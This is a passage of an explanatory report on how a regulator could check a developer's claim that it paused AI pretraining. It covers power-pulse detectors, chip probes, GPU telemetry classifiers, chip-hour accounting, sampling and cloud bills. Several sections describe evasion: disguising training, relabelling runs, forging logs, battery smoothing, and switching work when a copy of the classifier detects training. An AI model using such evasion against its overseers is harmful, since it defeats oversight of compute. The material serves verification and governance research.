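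More frequent readings of past power use are occasionally available. Some utilities have instruments called phasor measurement units, which report 30 or 60 times a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, had a year of such data. Dominion's analysts used it to show that some power swings, at first thought to be a sign of an unstable grid, were the regular cycle of a computing load, which repeated about every two and a half seconds.

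A regulator shouldn't count on being that lucky. Newkirk and colleagues write that researchers typically can't retrieve real-time power measurements months or years after a training run. Some of the data they worked with had only one reading every five minutes. For the engineer's 40 days, the regulator will probably get only bills and interval data. The preservation letter to the power supplier should still ask for everything, including readings the supplier would normally average and discard.

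### Why synchronised training makes power pulse

Fast readings are useful because they can capture the repeated steps of pretraining. In each step, every chip first processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change, which uses close to full power. The chips then exchange their results so that every copy of the model makes the same change, and they use much less power while they wait for one another. Thousands of chips do this together, so the whole hall's power rises and falls too, often about once a second.

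Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this cycle mathematically from published measurements. In their model, training runs repeat the cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, spend 55% to 80% of each cycle computing, and draw about 30% less power during the exchange. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, describe deeper swings, estimating that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. The invented hall's load would swing by about 5 MW in every cycle using Ko and Zhu's figures, or about 9 MW using Jensen and colleagues'.

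During inference, each group of chips handles its own stream of requests, so the servers' power draws don't rise and fall together, and their variations largely cancel. Suppose each of the 2,048 servers varied by 1 kW. The hall's total draw would vary by about 2,000 kW if they all moved together, but by only about 45 kW if they moved independently, because the total of independent variations grows with the square root of the number of servers.

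"Once a second" is a rule of thumb, since the timing depends on the model, the chips and the network that connects them. In a recording that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. The sources also disagree on the shape of the pattern, as Chaudhary and colleagues describe power spiking when the chips communicate, while the others describe a drop. An inspector who expects one particular pattern could miss a real training run.

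### Looking for the pulse with a fast meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on the building's supply could detect this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they generated artificial five-minute ones. In one group, a large training run took 90% of the power available for computing, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the other group, inference replaced the large run and the small jobs stayed. For each setting, they compared 200 recordings from each group.

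The software cuts a recording into overlapping 16-second slices and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for one strong oscillation that persists from slice to slice, even if it gradually speeds up or slows down. Astronomers use the same technique, called Viterbi tracking, to search for gravitational waves. Allowing for drift matters because the whole run has to wait for its slowest chip, so an overheating server or a congested cable changes the timing. A simpler test that looks for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

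With a threshold that flagged 1% of the innocent recordings, the tracker found at least 96% of the training runs, and all of them when the drift was moderate or absent. These figures apply to an operator that does not try to hide the training.

The meter has to read at least twice a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. Averaging for longer erases the pulse. A reading averaged over τ seconds shrinks a cycle that repeats f times a second by the factor

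|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

For a cycle of exactly one second, a half-second average keeps 64% of the swing. A one-second average removes it entirely, because every reading covers one whole rise and fall. With one-second averages, detection in the simulation fell to 32%. Reading the meter only once a second lowered it to 33%, because a slow meter can sample each cycle at the same point and record a constant level. These results rule out using 15-minute data and most grid telemetry to detect such cycles.

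The main weakness is that the data were simulated. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, but they couldn't check it against a full-scale facility because companies keep such data private. Kimpson and colleagues had to write the inference model themselves, and they haven't compared it with measured traces. The 96% therefore measures how well the software finds a simulated pulse. If real inference is more rhythmic than the simulated inference, false alarms will be more common than 1%.

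Real power recordings at a suitable speed exist for small clusters. Vercellino and colleagues published measurements of training, fine-tuning and inference on H100 chips, taken ten times a second. Their largest jobs used 64 chips (16 servers with four each), and the readings came from sensors in the servers, not from an outside meter. The data would help to check the inference model, but they wouldn't show whether it works on a hall with 16,384 chips.

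### Probes on single chips

Inspectors with access to the hall can measure power much more closely. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and sampled the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models, each running inference and three forms of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI.

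The researchers then trained a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. It decides first whether a recording is AI work and then whether it is training or inference. They tested it on language models they had not used to train it, and it got 97% right. By their design, about 510 of the 930 recordings were training, so always answering "training" would have scored 55%. Training is recognisable mostly from the moment when the chip updates the weights, a step that inference lacks. Memory speed limits that operation, so the current drops briefly in a distinctive way.

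Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a single H200 but taught the software only what permitted work looks like (idling and two kinds of inference) and had it flag anything else. Inspectors therefore don't have to foresee every form that forbidden training might take. He collected 23.4 hours of recordings in all. On the test day he inserted 192 episodes of training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, into a stream of inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188, typically within three seconds of the start. During 8.8 hours of declared work it raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle.

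This monitor's reliability depends on its reference recording of permitted work. When the reference left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip idled, which anyone would notice. A different gap in the reference left it unable to detect the training at all, with no outward sign of a fault. The regulator would have to supervise the reference recording and occasionally run a known training job to check whether the monitor reacts.

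When researchers disguised the training, detection fell. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest cases, it fell to between 48% and 88% of recordings, before an extra check raised it again. In the hardest cases simulated by Kimpson and colleagues, it fell to 27% of five-minute observations, but a full day of watching still caught 87% of the runs.

Inspectors could probe a few randomly chosen chips instead of all 16,384. If one job occupied every chip in the hall, as the engineer says, the chips they picked would all show the same kind of work. Even if only half of the chips were training, the chance that ten random picks would miss every one of them is about 1 in 1,000. But a probe sits inside the server, so the provider would have to let inspectors open the racks, which could not be done discreetly, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the method to need continuous on-site monitoring. Both studies also used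 a single type of chip, and neither could show what happens when thousands work together. Telemetry recorded by the chips themselves would remove the need for probes, but the operator controls the software that produces it.

### Innocent patterns, and training without a pattern

A regular pulse in a building's power can come from equipment unrelated to AI. Dominion found an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 cycles a second in an area of Northern Virginia with many data centres. According to Cheerla, the facility's owner confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that keep servers running through a power cut. He says the oscillation lasted about two hours, whereas Mughees and colleagues describe it as persisting over several months.

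An oscillation of 14.7 cycles a second is far faster than a training cycle, but a cheap meter could make the two look alike. Suppose a meter takes an instant reading exactly twice a second. The oscillation completes 7.35 cycles between readings, and the data reflect only the leftover 0.35. They would therefore show a false rhythm of 0.7 cycles a second, well inside the range where Kimpson and colleagues search for training. A meter that reads 60 times a second would avoid this error, so the regulator should buy one that exceeds the minimum.

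A chip's power draw can also pulse because of its own circuitry. Kimpson and colleagues measured an older NVIDIA chip, the A100, and found that its power-management circuit produced a pulse of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. They expect this to fade in a large hall, since the circuits of different chips aren't synchronised. Some permitted AI work may be a greater problem, because servers that process a large batch of test questions, or that only read in long prompts, can repeat the same operation in step and look like a training run in the power records.

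Batteries can cause the opposite error by hiding the pulse of training. Power companies dislike loads that swing by several megawatts a second, because generators can't follow them. Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, limits a site's fluctuations to 10 MW when they repeat 0.1 to 5 times a second, according to Cheerla. Two halls like the invented one, training in step, could exceed that. Jensen and colleagues built a unit with batteries and filters that goes between a rack and the rest of the building. In a small prototype, it spread an 80% drop in power over 30 seconds or more. A data centre may have bought such equipment to satisfy the grid, and a meter upstream would then find no pulse whatever the chips were doing.

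So a regulator can't treat a smooth power graph as proof that nobody was training. It can meter the power between the batteries and the chips, or meter the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the load they are smoothing. Batteries barely affect the slower records, because they shift electricity by a few seconds and leave the total almost unchanged, so the comparison of 2 MW with 20 MW still holds.

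Reinforcement learning is the hardest case, and in the invented example it is the most likely innocent explanation. Because it mixes inference with updates to the weights, its power record would probably alternate between the two patterns, in proportions that depend on the task. None of the three detection studies included reinforcement learning. All three were designed to separate training from inference, so permitted reinforcement learning or fine-tuning could correctly set off an alarm even though there was no breach.

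Power records may partly distinguish fine-tuning from large-scale training. Ko and Zhu report that power pulses more slowly during fine-tuning, at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second, and drops further, by about 80%. A pulse at 1.2 cycles a second would therefore be evidence against fine-tuning. But the ranges for the two activities overlap between 0.5 and 0.7, and Ko and Zhu took their fine-tuning range from measurements of servers, not whole halls. A regulator could use the difference to decide which hall to look at first, but shouldn't base a finding on it.

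### How many false alarms to expect

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce too many alarms to investigate. At a rate of 1% for each five-minute recording, a hall that produces 288 recordings a day would have about three false alarms a day. Fifty halls would have about 144 a day, which is too many to investigate.

Kimpson and colleagues reduce this by combining evidence over time. They compare each five-minute recording with 5,000 simulated innocent ones to get p, roughly the share of innocent recordings that look at least as suspicious. They convert p into a score of 1 ÷ (2√p), multiply the scores together as the day goes on, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An ordinary recording with p = 0.5 scores 0.7 and lowers the product. One with p = 0.01 scores 5, and five of those in a row raise the product from 1 to 3,125. With this conversion, the chance of ever raising a false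 alarm is at most 0.1%, provided an innocent hall's recordings are independent of one another.

That guarantee covers one continuous test, however long it lasts. But the product shrinks during weeks of innocent work, and a test that had been running for months would be slow to react to a new training run. A regulator would do better to start afresh each day and accept a 0.1% risk each time:

50 halls × 365 days × 0.001 ≈ 18 false alarms a year

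In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the method raised three alarms, a rate of 0.15%. With so few alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%, or 9 to 80 false alarms a year across the 50 halls. If one of the halls began a forbidden run, its first alarm would be one of about 19, so a single alarm would have a 5% chance of being genuine. At the invented price of $1 million per request to see a developer's logs, following up all 19 would cost about $19 million.

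The single-chip monitor is worse in this respect. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours, which would be about 2.7 a day per chip, or 27 a day for ten chips. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but it suggests that the method is better for short inspections than for permanent monitoring of many chips.

Waiting a day to see whether an alarm repeats would remove most of the chance alarms. If each day is independent, a hall that raised a false alarm on Monday has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising another on Tuesday, so two in a row would happen somewhere among the 50 halls about once in 55 years. A real pretraining run would set off the alarm again the next day, but so would a faulty power supply or a nightly batch of evaluations. To recognize those, the regulator needs a list of each building's regular power patterns, recorded when it can be sure nobody is training there. Kimpson and colleagues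 suggest such a list, modelled on the catalogues astronomers keep of the hums their own instruments produce.

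## Accounting for the chips

Power readings can show that a hall was busy, but not that its work was forbidden. The regulator can approach the question differently, by asking the developer to explain what all of its chips did during the pause. If documented, permitted work filled nearly all the available time, there was no room for the run the engineer describes. Scher and Thiergart call this approach "compute accounting". It produces a chip-hour balance:

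unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of documented work

### The balance in the invented case

The developer's 200,000 chips could deliver 192 million chip-hours in 40 days. The alleged run would have used 15.7 million of them, or 8.2%. Suppose the developer hands over this account, which is also invented:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share | What could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 96.0 million | 50% | Request logs; stored outputs |
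| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 57.6 million | 30% | Launch settings; saved copies of the weights |
| Evaluation | 9.6 million | 5% | Test results with dates |
| Idle or under repair | 23.0 million | 12% | Power readings; repair records |
| Unexplained | 5.8 million | 3% | Nothing |

The unexplained 5.8 million chip-hours are too few for a run of 15.7 million, so if the rest of the table is right, the run can't have happened as described. They are enough for a smaller run, such as 6,000 chips training for the full 40 days or all 16,384 for about two weeks. Because this developer promised to stop even small pretraining runs, a 3% remainder can refute the engineer's account without clearing the developer.

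A developer hiding a training run is unlikely to leave it in the last row. It could record the run as reinforcement learning or idle time, since each of those rows is larger than the whole run. It would need to disguise only 10 million chip-hours, about 5% of what it documented, because the rest would fit in the remainder. Leaving 10,384 chips off the list would work equally well.

Honest errors can be almost as large. If 20,000 of the chips arrived halfway through the 40 days but the regulator counted them from the first day, it would overstate the available time by 9.6 million chip-hours. The regulator should also keep a separate balance for each type of chip, because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one.

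### Counting the chips

Purchase and delivery records are the obvious place to start, because the seller has a copy that the developer can't alter. They show what the developer bought, but not what it still has, when it switched the chips on, or what a subsidiary rented on its behalf. No official list fills these gaps, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in use.

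Serial numbers let an inspector match chips to the developer's records. Manufacturers often burn a number into each chip, which an inspector can read from the chip itself or through software. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed asking for randomly chosen chips by number, so that an owner who had secretly resold some couldn't produce them. This check finds chips that have left the site. The regulator should also pick chips in the hall and look for them on the developer's list, to find any that the developer never declared.

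Both checks require a site visit. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and checking their identities within a year, with no new technology. But a count shows only where the chips are at the time of the visit. A developer could also move servers from one building to another between visits, so that inspectors counted them twice. Visiting the sites on the same day would prevent that. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings could send the selected servers, without their storage drives, to a neutral site.

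### Accounting for the hours

The scheduler's log is the best single record of how the developer used its chips, because it gives the size and duration of every job that went through it. The log has three weaknesses:

- It records the chips that a job reserved, whether or not the job used them.
- It leaves out work that ran outside the scheduler. Servers that answer customers often belong to a separate system, and an administrator can withdraw a block of servers for "maintenance" and start a program on them by hand.
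- The developer's own staff can edit it.

The regulator can compare the log with records someone else keeps, such as the cloud provider's usage data or the power readings. If the log listed a block of 2,048 servers as under maintenance for 40 days while they were drawing 20 MW, the developer would need to explain why.

Proving that a job took place doesn't prove that it needed as many chip-hours as the developer claims. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not had formal peer review, describe three ways to test the claim. The simplest assumes that the developer worked efficiently:

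chip-hours accounted for = operations in the documented work ÷ (chip's top speed per hour × achievable efficiency)

An NVIDIA H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. Training commonly reaches about half of that speed. Suppose the developer says that a reinforcement-learning job took 20 million chip-hours, but can document only 1.8 × 10^25 operations. At half speed, that work needs 10 million chip-hours. The other 10 million would raise the unexplained total from 5.8 million to 15.8 million, just enough for the engineer's run.

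An honest developer could fail this test because efficiency varies so widely. Baker and colleagues report a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, so half speed may be far too much to expect. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the expected efficiency on what similar jobs have achieved in practice, which still leaves a wide margin of error.

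Their second method estimates the number of operations from power measurements and limits how much repeated calculation the developer may claim. The third compares the pattern of power use, or of data moving between chips, with the pattern the declared job should produce. Both methods would need finer measurements than most data centres keep.

#### Stored checkpoints

A long training job regularly saves the model's weights so that it can restart after a fault. These saved copies, called checkpoints, help determine whether the job was pretraining, which the scheduler's log can't settle. Pretraining normally starts from random weights, which produce gibberish, while reinforcement learning starts from a model that already works. If the earliest checkpoint from the disputed job is a competent model that the developer had before the pause, the engineer's colleague was probably wrong.

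But the developer could have resumed an old pretraining run, or hidden one long run by reporting it as several short ones, each starting where the last had stopped. Shavit proposes requiring every run to begin from verifiably random numbers. That would work for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning, which has to start from an existing model.

An examiner can also test whether the checkpoints are genuine. In a method called proof-of-learning, the examiner repeats the training between two neighbouring checkpoints with the same data and settings, then sees whether the result approximately matches the second checkpoint. Small hardware errors prevent an exact match. Repeating a few short segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. However, researchers have found ways to fake records that pass the original test.

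Baker and colleagues collect further tests from later research. One checks whether the model has memorised the data it saw most recently, as real models do. Another looks for sudden jumps in the weights, which may show that someone has joined records of different runs. They note that experiments on such defences have been limited.

The developer may no longer have the checkpoints. Each can take up terabytes, which gives companies good reason to delete old ones, so a preservation order should specifically name checkpoints.

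### Telemetry from the chips

NVIDIA's standard management software provides continuous readings of a chip's condition. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether these readings can reveal training. It uses nine of them, taken once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. None of these exposes the model, the data or the code, so a developer would have less reason to withhold them than its launch settings.

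Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, totalling about 117 chip-hours. The runs included training, inference, and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Rahman and Tajdari then trained a classifier on 30-second windows of the recordings, and it labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

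In the invented account, customers' requests, evaluation and idle time add up to 128.6 million chip-hours. A classifier with that false-alarm rate, 3.06%, would wrongly count about 3.9 million of them as training, a quarter of the size of the alleged run. Regulators could raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more real training.

#### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training in 20 ways over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. They slowed the chips down, mixed training with inference, added idle time and imitated cryptocurrency mining. To test the classifier on disguises it hadn't been trained on, they left out one family at a time, trained it on the rest, and tested it on the missing one. It caught 92.2% on average.

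In the last round, the evader could inspect the previous classifier's internals. One trick placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. Another ran a copy of the classifier alongside the job and switched to other work whenever the copy began to detect training. These tricks evaded the old classifier up to 94% of the time. The new classifier was trained on related tricks but still caught only 43% to 87% of those not in its training data.

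Training across several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, partly because the chips have to exchange data in a recognisable way. That is encouraging for a case involving 16,384 chips, though the largest test used eight. Training on a piece of text also takes about three times as much computing as reading it, so an evader can spread out the extra energy use but can't avoid it.

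Like the power-based detectors, the classifier can't tell permitted training from forbidden training, so it would help little with the 57.6 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in the invented case. It would help more with the other three documented rows, where any long stretch of training on thousands of chips would contradict the developer's account. The regulator would still need checkpoints or launch settings to check the permitted training.

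#### Whose readings to trust

The results hold only if nobody has tampered with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a working system would need: a way of reading the chip that the operator can't interfere with, a signature on the data as it travels, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. Without these protections, an operator could send the regulator old readings from a permitted job.

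The alleged run was on rented chips, so the cloud provider may have readings that the developer couldn't alter. A cloud customer usually controls its own programs but not the underlying machine, although some providers give the customer control of the entire machine. For chips that the developer owns, the regulator could add up the reported power and compare the total with the building's meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale, comparing one desktop computer's reported power with a smart plug's reading.

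In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) measure how a chip responds to computing tasks, looking for signals that remain usable even when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. These tests require access to the chip while they run, so they can't show what it did earlier.

The old readings may also be gone. Nine readings a second from each of 16,384 chips come to about 510 billion over 40 days, and an operator that keeps any record of them will probably keep averages. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies partly on how the readings change from second to second, which an hourly average would erase.

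### Checking a random sample

No regulator could verify 192 million chip-hours one by one, but it doesn't have to. It can pick some at random, each meaning one particular chip during one particular hour, and ask the developer to prove what that chip was doing. If a share *m* of the chip-hours is misdeclared, the chance that *n* samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

To reach a 95% chance, the regulator needs

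*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *m*)

For the engineer's run, *m* is 0.082 and the formula gives 36 samples. The result depends on the share of chips misdeclared and hardly at all on the total, so 36 samples would also be enough for a developer with two million chips if the hidden run used the same 8.2%. Smaller runs need many more samples, as the table shows for the invented developer. The table's last column assumes that each check exposes a false entry only half the time.

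| Hidden run lasting 40 days | Share of chip-hours | Samples if every check works | Samples if half the checks work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 chips | 8.2% | 36 | 72 |
| 6,000 chips | 3% | 99 | 199 |
| 2,000 chips | 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 200 chips | 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers depend on the regulator choosing the samples itself, from a complete list of chips, after the developer has committed to its account. If the developer learned the selection first, it could prepare evidence for those 36 hours and leave the other entries false. The easiest way to commit the developer to its account is to have it deposit a hash of the account, which would expose any later change. The regulator can then draw the samples, and the developer can keep the full account private until it has to explain a particular entry.

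"Fully checked" is the most demanding assumption. The regulator can't verify one line of the scheduler's log against another line of the same log. If the developer can alter its logs and doesn't have to produce other evidence, it could relabel the whole run as inference, and all 36 samples would pass. The regulator needs evidence that would be hard to fabricate, such as outputs that customers received or a segment of training that it can repeat. If the developer's forgeries passed 80% of these checks, the regulator would need 182 samples, and if they always passed, no number would be enough.

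Finding an error in the sample doesn't prove a breach either. If 2% of an honest developer's entries contain clerical errors, a sample of 36 has a 52% chance of including at least one. The regulator should first ask what the chip was actually doing, then draw more samples around the error. A clerical error would affect one job, whereas the alleged run would have left the same false entry for thousands of neighbouring chips.

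Checking only the hall that the engineer named would take less work, since almost any sample there would detect the run if the claim were true. But sampling every site protects the engineer in the same way as a broad preservation order.

### Where the method comes from

Shavit's 2023 paper proposed a system for enforcing rules on large training runs, either by a government or between rival states. Most later work builds on this system, which has three parts. Software built into each chip saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments and records a hash of it. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints, and must show which run produced each snapshot. Governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can stockpile them secretly.

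Inspectors would then sample chips instead of chip-hours. Shavit's formula allows for the possibility that a chip took part in the run but saved no snapshot. For a run and an inspection period that both last *T* days, it comes to

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *m* × (1 − e^(−*fT*)))

where *p* is the chance of catching the run, *m* is now the share of chips that took part, and *f* is the average number of snapshots per day. With one snapshot every ten days, a chip that trained for 40 days has a 98% chance of having saved at least one. The invented case would again need 36 chips.

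The size of the run matters most, as in the table above. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. Catching a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 24,300 inspections a year, while catching one about 30 times larger would take 771. Watching for runs of that larger size across ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take roughly 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

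The proposal depends on solving problems that Shavit left open. No method of checking transcripts was provably secure against a determined forger. Someone also had to build a computing cluster that both sides trusted, where inspectors could repeat segments of training without seeing the developer's secrets. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Reinforcement learning was particularly difficult to check because the model generates its own training data as it goes, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance.

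Scher and Thiergart added estimates of how soon each piece could be ready, and alternatives that need less access. The most practical alternative limits the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might exchange data quickly among themselves, but their connection to the outside would be just fast enough to send text to customers and too slow for them to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling and watch it with cameras without seeing any code. But a developer that had paused only pretraining would object, since the limit would also hamper large reinforcement-learning jobs it was still allowed to run.

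Baker and colleagues divided the problem into three checks that can fail separately. The regulator has to confirm that declared work is genuine, that declared clusters did nothing else, and that no clusters are missing. They argue that a cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as good as that one. Another 100 samples from the scheduler's log would therefore add little if the regulator had never checked the list of chips.

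### What has to be in place before the pause

When the engineer's report arrives, the regulator can collect purchase records, rental contracts, serial numbers, scheduler logs and whatever checkpoints and telemetry still exist. It can also ask the developer to repeat parts of a declared job under supervision. These checks would probably expose a careless false account, but they would be much weaker against a developer that had planned the deception and controlled its own logs.

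The stronger checks, such as a camera, a meter on each server or a device that records traffic between chips, work only if they are running before the disputed work begins. Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to get around checks based on chips or attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure processor mounted next to each existing chip would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so no regulator could have fitted a developer's chips with these processors during one.

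Some preparation takes little effort, though. A developer could start depositing a hash of its scheduler log with the regulator every night. It could still enter a false job name at the time, but it couldn't rewrite 40 days of entries undetected after learning of a complaint. It could also agree to keep checkpoints and telemetry for a fixed time after any pause ends. Shavit similarly suggested in 2023 that responsible companies voluntarily publish hashes of their training transcripts.

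### Chips missing from the count

The balance can add up even if the developer trained on chips that aren't on the list. Those chips might be in a separate building, in a locked room in a known data centre, in servers the developer reported as scrapped, or rented under another company's name.

Hidden rooms are perhaps the easiest to look for. Baker and colleagues borrow a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a facility with its design documents, including during construction. Separate buildings are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that smaller ones would be too easy to hide among ordinary computing or industrial buildings. The engineer's 16,384 chips are well below that number. Satellite images can show a new building and its cooling equipment, but are unlikely to show whether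 it contains AI chips.

Both papers therefore favor tracking the chips. Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced ones when Scher and Thiergart were writing, so governments could record each chip as it left the factory and every later change of owner. This would do little to track the millions already sold. A developer might also split a training run between several small sites, although the connections between them would slow it down.

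A hidden site matters less to this allegation. The engineer saw the job on the company's ordinary scheduler, and the colleague said it ran in a hall that the cloud provider already lists under the developer's name. If the records for that hall are reliable and show only permitted work, the engineer's account is wrong, even if the developer has other sites. The regulator needs the complete list only if it wants to conclude that no forbidden training happened anywhere.

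Buying a second set of chips in secret would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, 16,384 chips cost about $490 million, not including the building. A developer would struggle to keep a purchase that large out of its accounts unless another company bought the chips and billed the developer for their use under a different description.

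## Reading cloud invoices and other payment records

The engineer says the developer rented the 16,384 chips from a cloud provider, so somebody had to pay for them. The provider writes the invoices and keeps its own copies, so they depend less on what the developer hands over than the chip-hour balance does. But an invoice shows what the provider charges under a contract, and for the largest AI customers that can have little to do with what the chips did.

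### What a cloud bill contains

*Line item details*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines the columns in AWS's detailed bills. They include the account that used the service, the start and end times, the quantity, the rate and a code for the type of usage. For example, the code "USW2-BoxUsage:m2.2xlarge" means a certain size of high-memory server in Oregon. The table applies these columns to the engineer's claim.

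| Part of the bill | What it could show in the invented case | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Machine type and region | Whether the developer rented AI servers in the right area | One region can contain many halls |
| Quantity | 2,048 servers for 960 hours, or about 1.97 million server-hours | Anyone who reads servers as chips gets an eighth of the true figure |
| Start and end times | Whether the usage fell within the pause | AWS uses universal time, so 6 p.m. in California in summer appears as the next day |
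| Account | Which team or subsidiary used the servers | Several teams can share an account |
| Type of charge | On-demand use, reserved capacity, a credit or a refund | The fee for reserved capacity is on a different line from its use |
| Storage and data transfer | Something about the kind of work | The amounts are tiny beside the cost of the chips |

None of these columns identifies the program that ran on a server. AWS may revise a finished bill if it later applies a credit or refund for that month, so the regulator should ask for every version.

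At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the engineer's 15.7 million chip-hours would cost about $31 million. A 40-day job always spans at least two monthly bills. If it began on the 21st of a 30-day month, about $7.9 million would appear on the first bill and $23.6 million on the second.

Estimating the number of chips from the dollar amount is much less reliable, because large customers negotiate private prices. The same $31 million would rent about 10,900 chips for 40 days at $3 per chip-hour, or 21,800 at $1.50. A regulator should therefore ask for quantities as well as dollar amounts.

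The cost column on an AWS bill can be zero. Customers can reserve servers at a discount by committing to pay for them in advance. AWS then sets the ordinary rate on the usage line to zero and charges the reservation fee elsewhere. An auditor who sorted the bill by cost would find even the largest job at the bottom of the list if it ran on reserved servers.

### Paying for idle chips

A customer with reserved capacity pays for it even when the chips sit idle. AWS bills do separate used from idle capacity to some extent, since AWS's *Reservation columns* includes a field for the unused part of an upfront fee. The biggest AI contracts may not give even this detail. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a flat fee that doesn't show how much the chips are used.

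Other contracts set a minimum spend. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Because the minimum covers about ten years, a 40-day pause might never show up in a shortfall payment. Anthropic also records computing costs "as compute becomes available to us", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so its books show the same cost whether a chip is idle or busy.

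If the invented developer had reserved the hall for a year, the provider would have charged it $23.6 million for every 30 days before, during and after the pause. The charge would be the same whether or not the engineer was right, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Extra purchases are more informative. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys short-term capacity, usually at a higher price per unit, when demand exceeds what it has. A developer that did this during its pause would need to explain why, though a surge in customers would be a good explanation.

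### Training without an invoice

A missing cloud charge is weak evidence that training stopped if the developer owns the chips. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centres. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), partners will supply the property, power and day-to-day operation, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The payment records for such a site would be leases and service contracts, with no hourly bill for chips.

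Even when a developer rents its chips, one provider's bill may cover only part of the work. UA.News describes software that Anthropic built to spread its work across several makers' chips. The regulator needs the full list of suppliers before it treats a gap in one bill as meaningful.

A different company may also have paid. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and that governments compare payments with customs data. They list shell companies as the obvious way around this. In the invented case, the regulator could avoid the problem by asking the provider who used each server in the hall, rather than what the developer bought. That would also expose an affiliate or a customer nobody had heard of.

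Bills can also arrive late, particularly if the parties settle quarterly or annually. And a developer can pay for computing with credits instead of cash, as OpenAI did.

### What leaked payments revealed about OpenAI

Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* cites leaked documents about OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. According to these documents, OpenAI spent $5.02 billion on inference on Microsoft's Azure cloud service in the first half of 2025, and $8.67 billion by the end of September. Earlier press reports had given OpenAI's "cost of revenue" for the first half as $2.5 billion, which Zitron takes to be mainly inference.

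The numbers in the documents can also be checked against OpenAI's reported revenue, because OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Microsoft's share for the first half was $454.7 million, which implies revenue of about $2.3 billion, but the press had reported $4.3 billion. Zitron said he couldn't reconcile the two figures.

One possible explanation is that Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20% of its own sales of OpenAI's models. If the leaked figure was net of those payments, about $2 billion of such sales would explain the gap. Outsiders can't tell whether it was net, so a single unknown contract term could change the revenue estimate by almost half.

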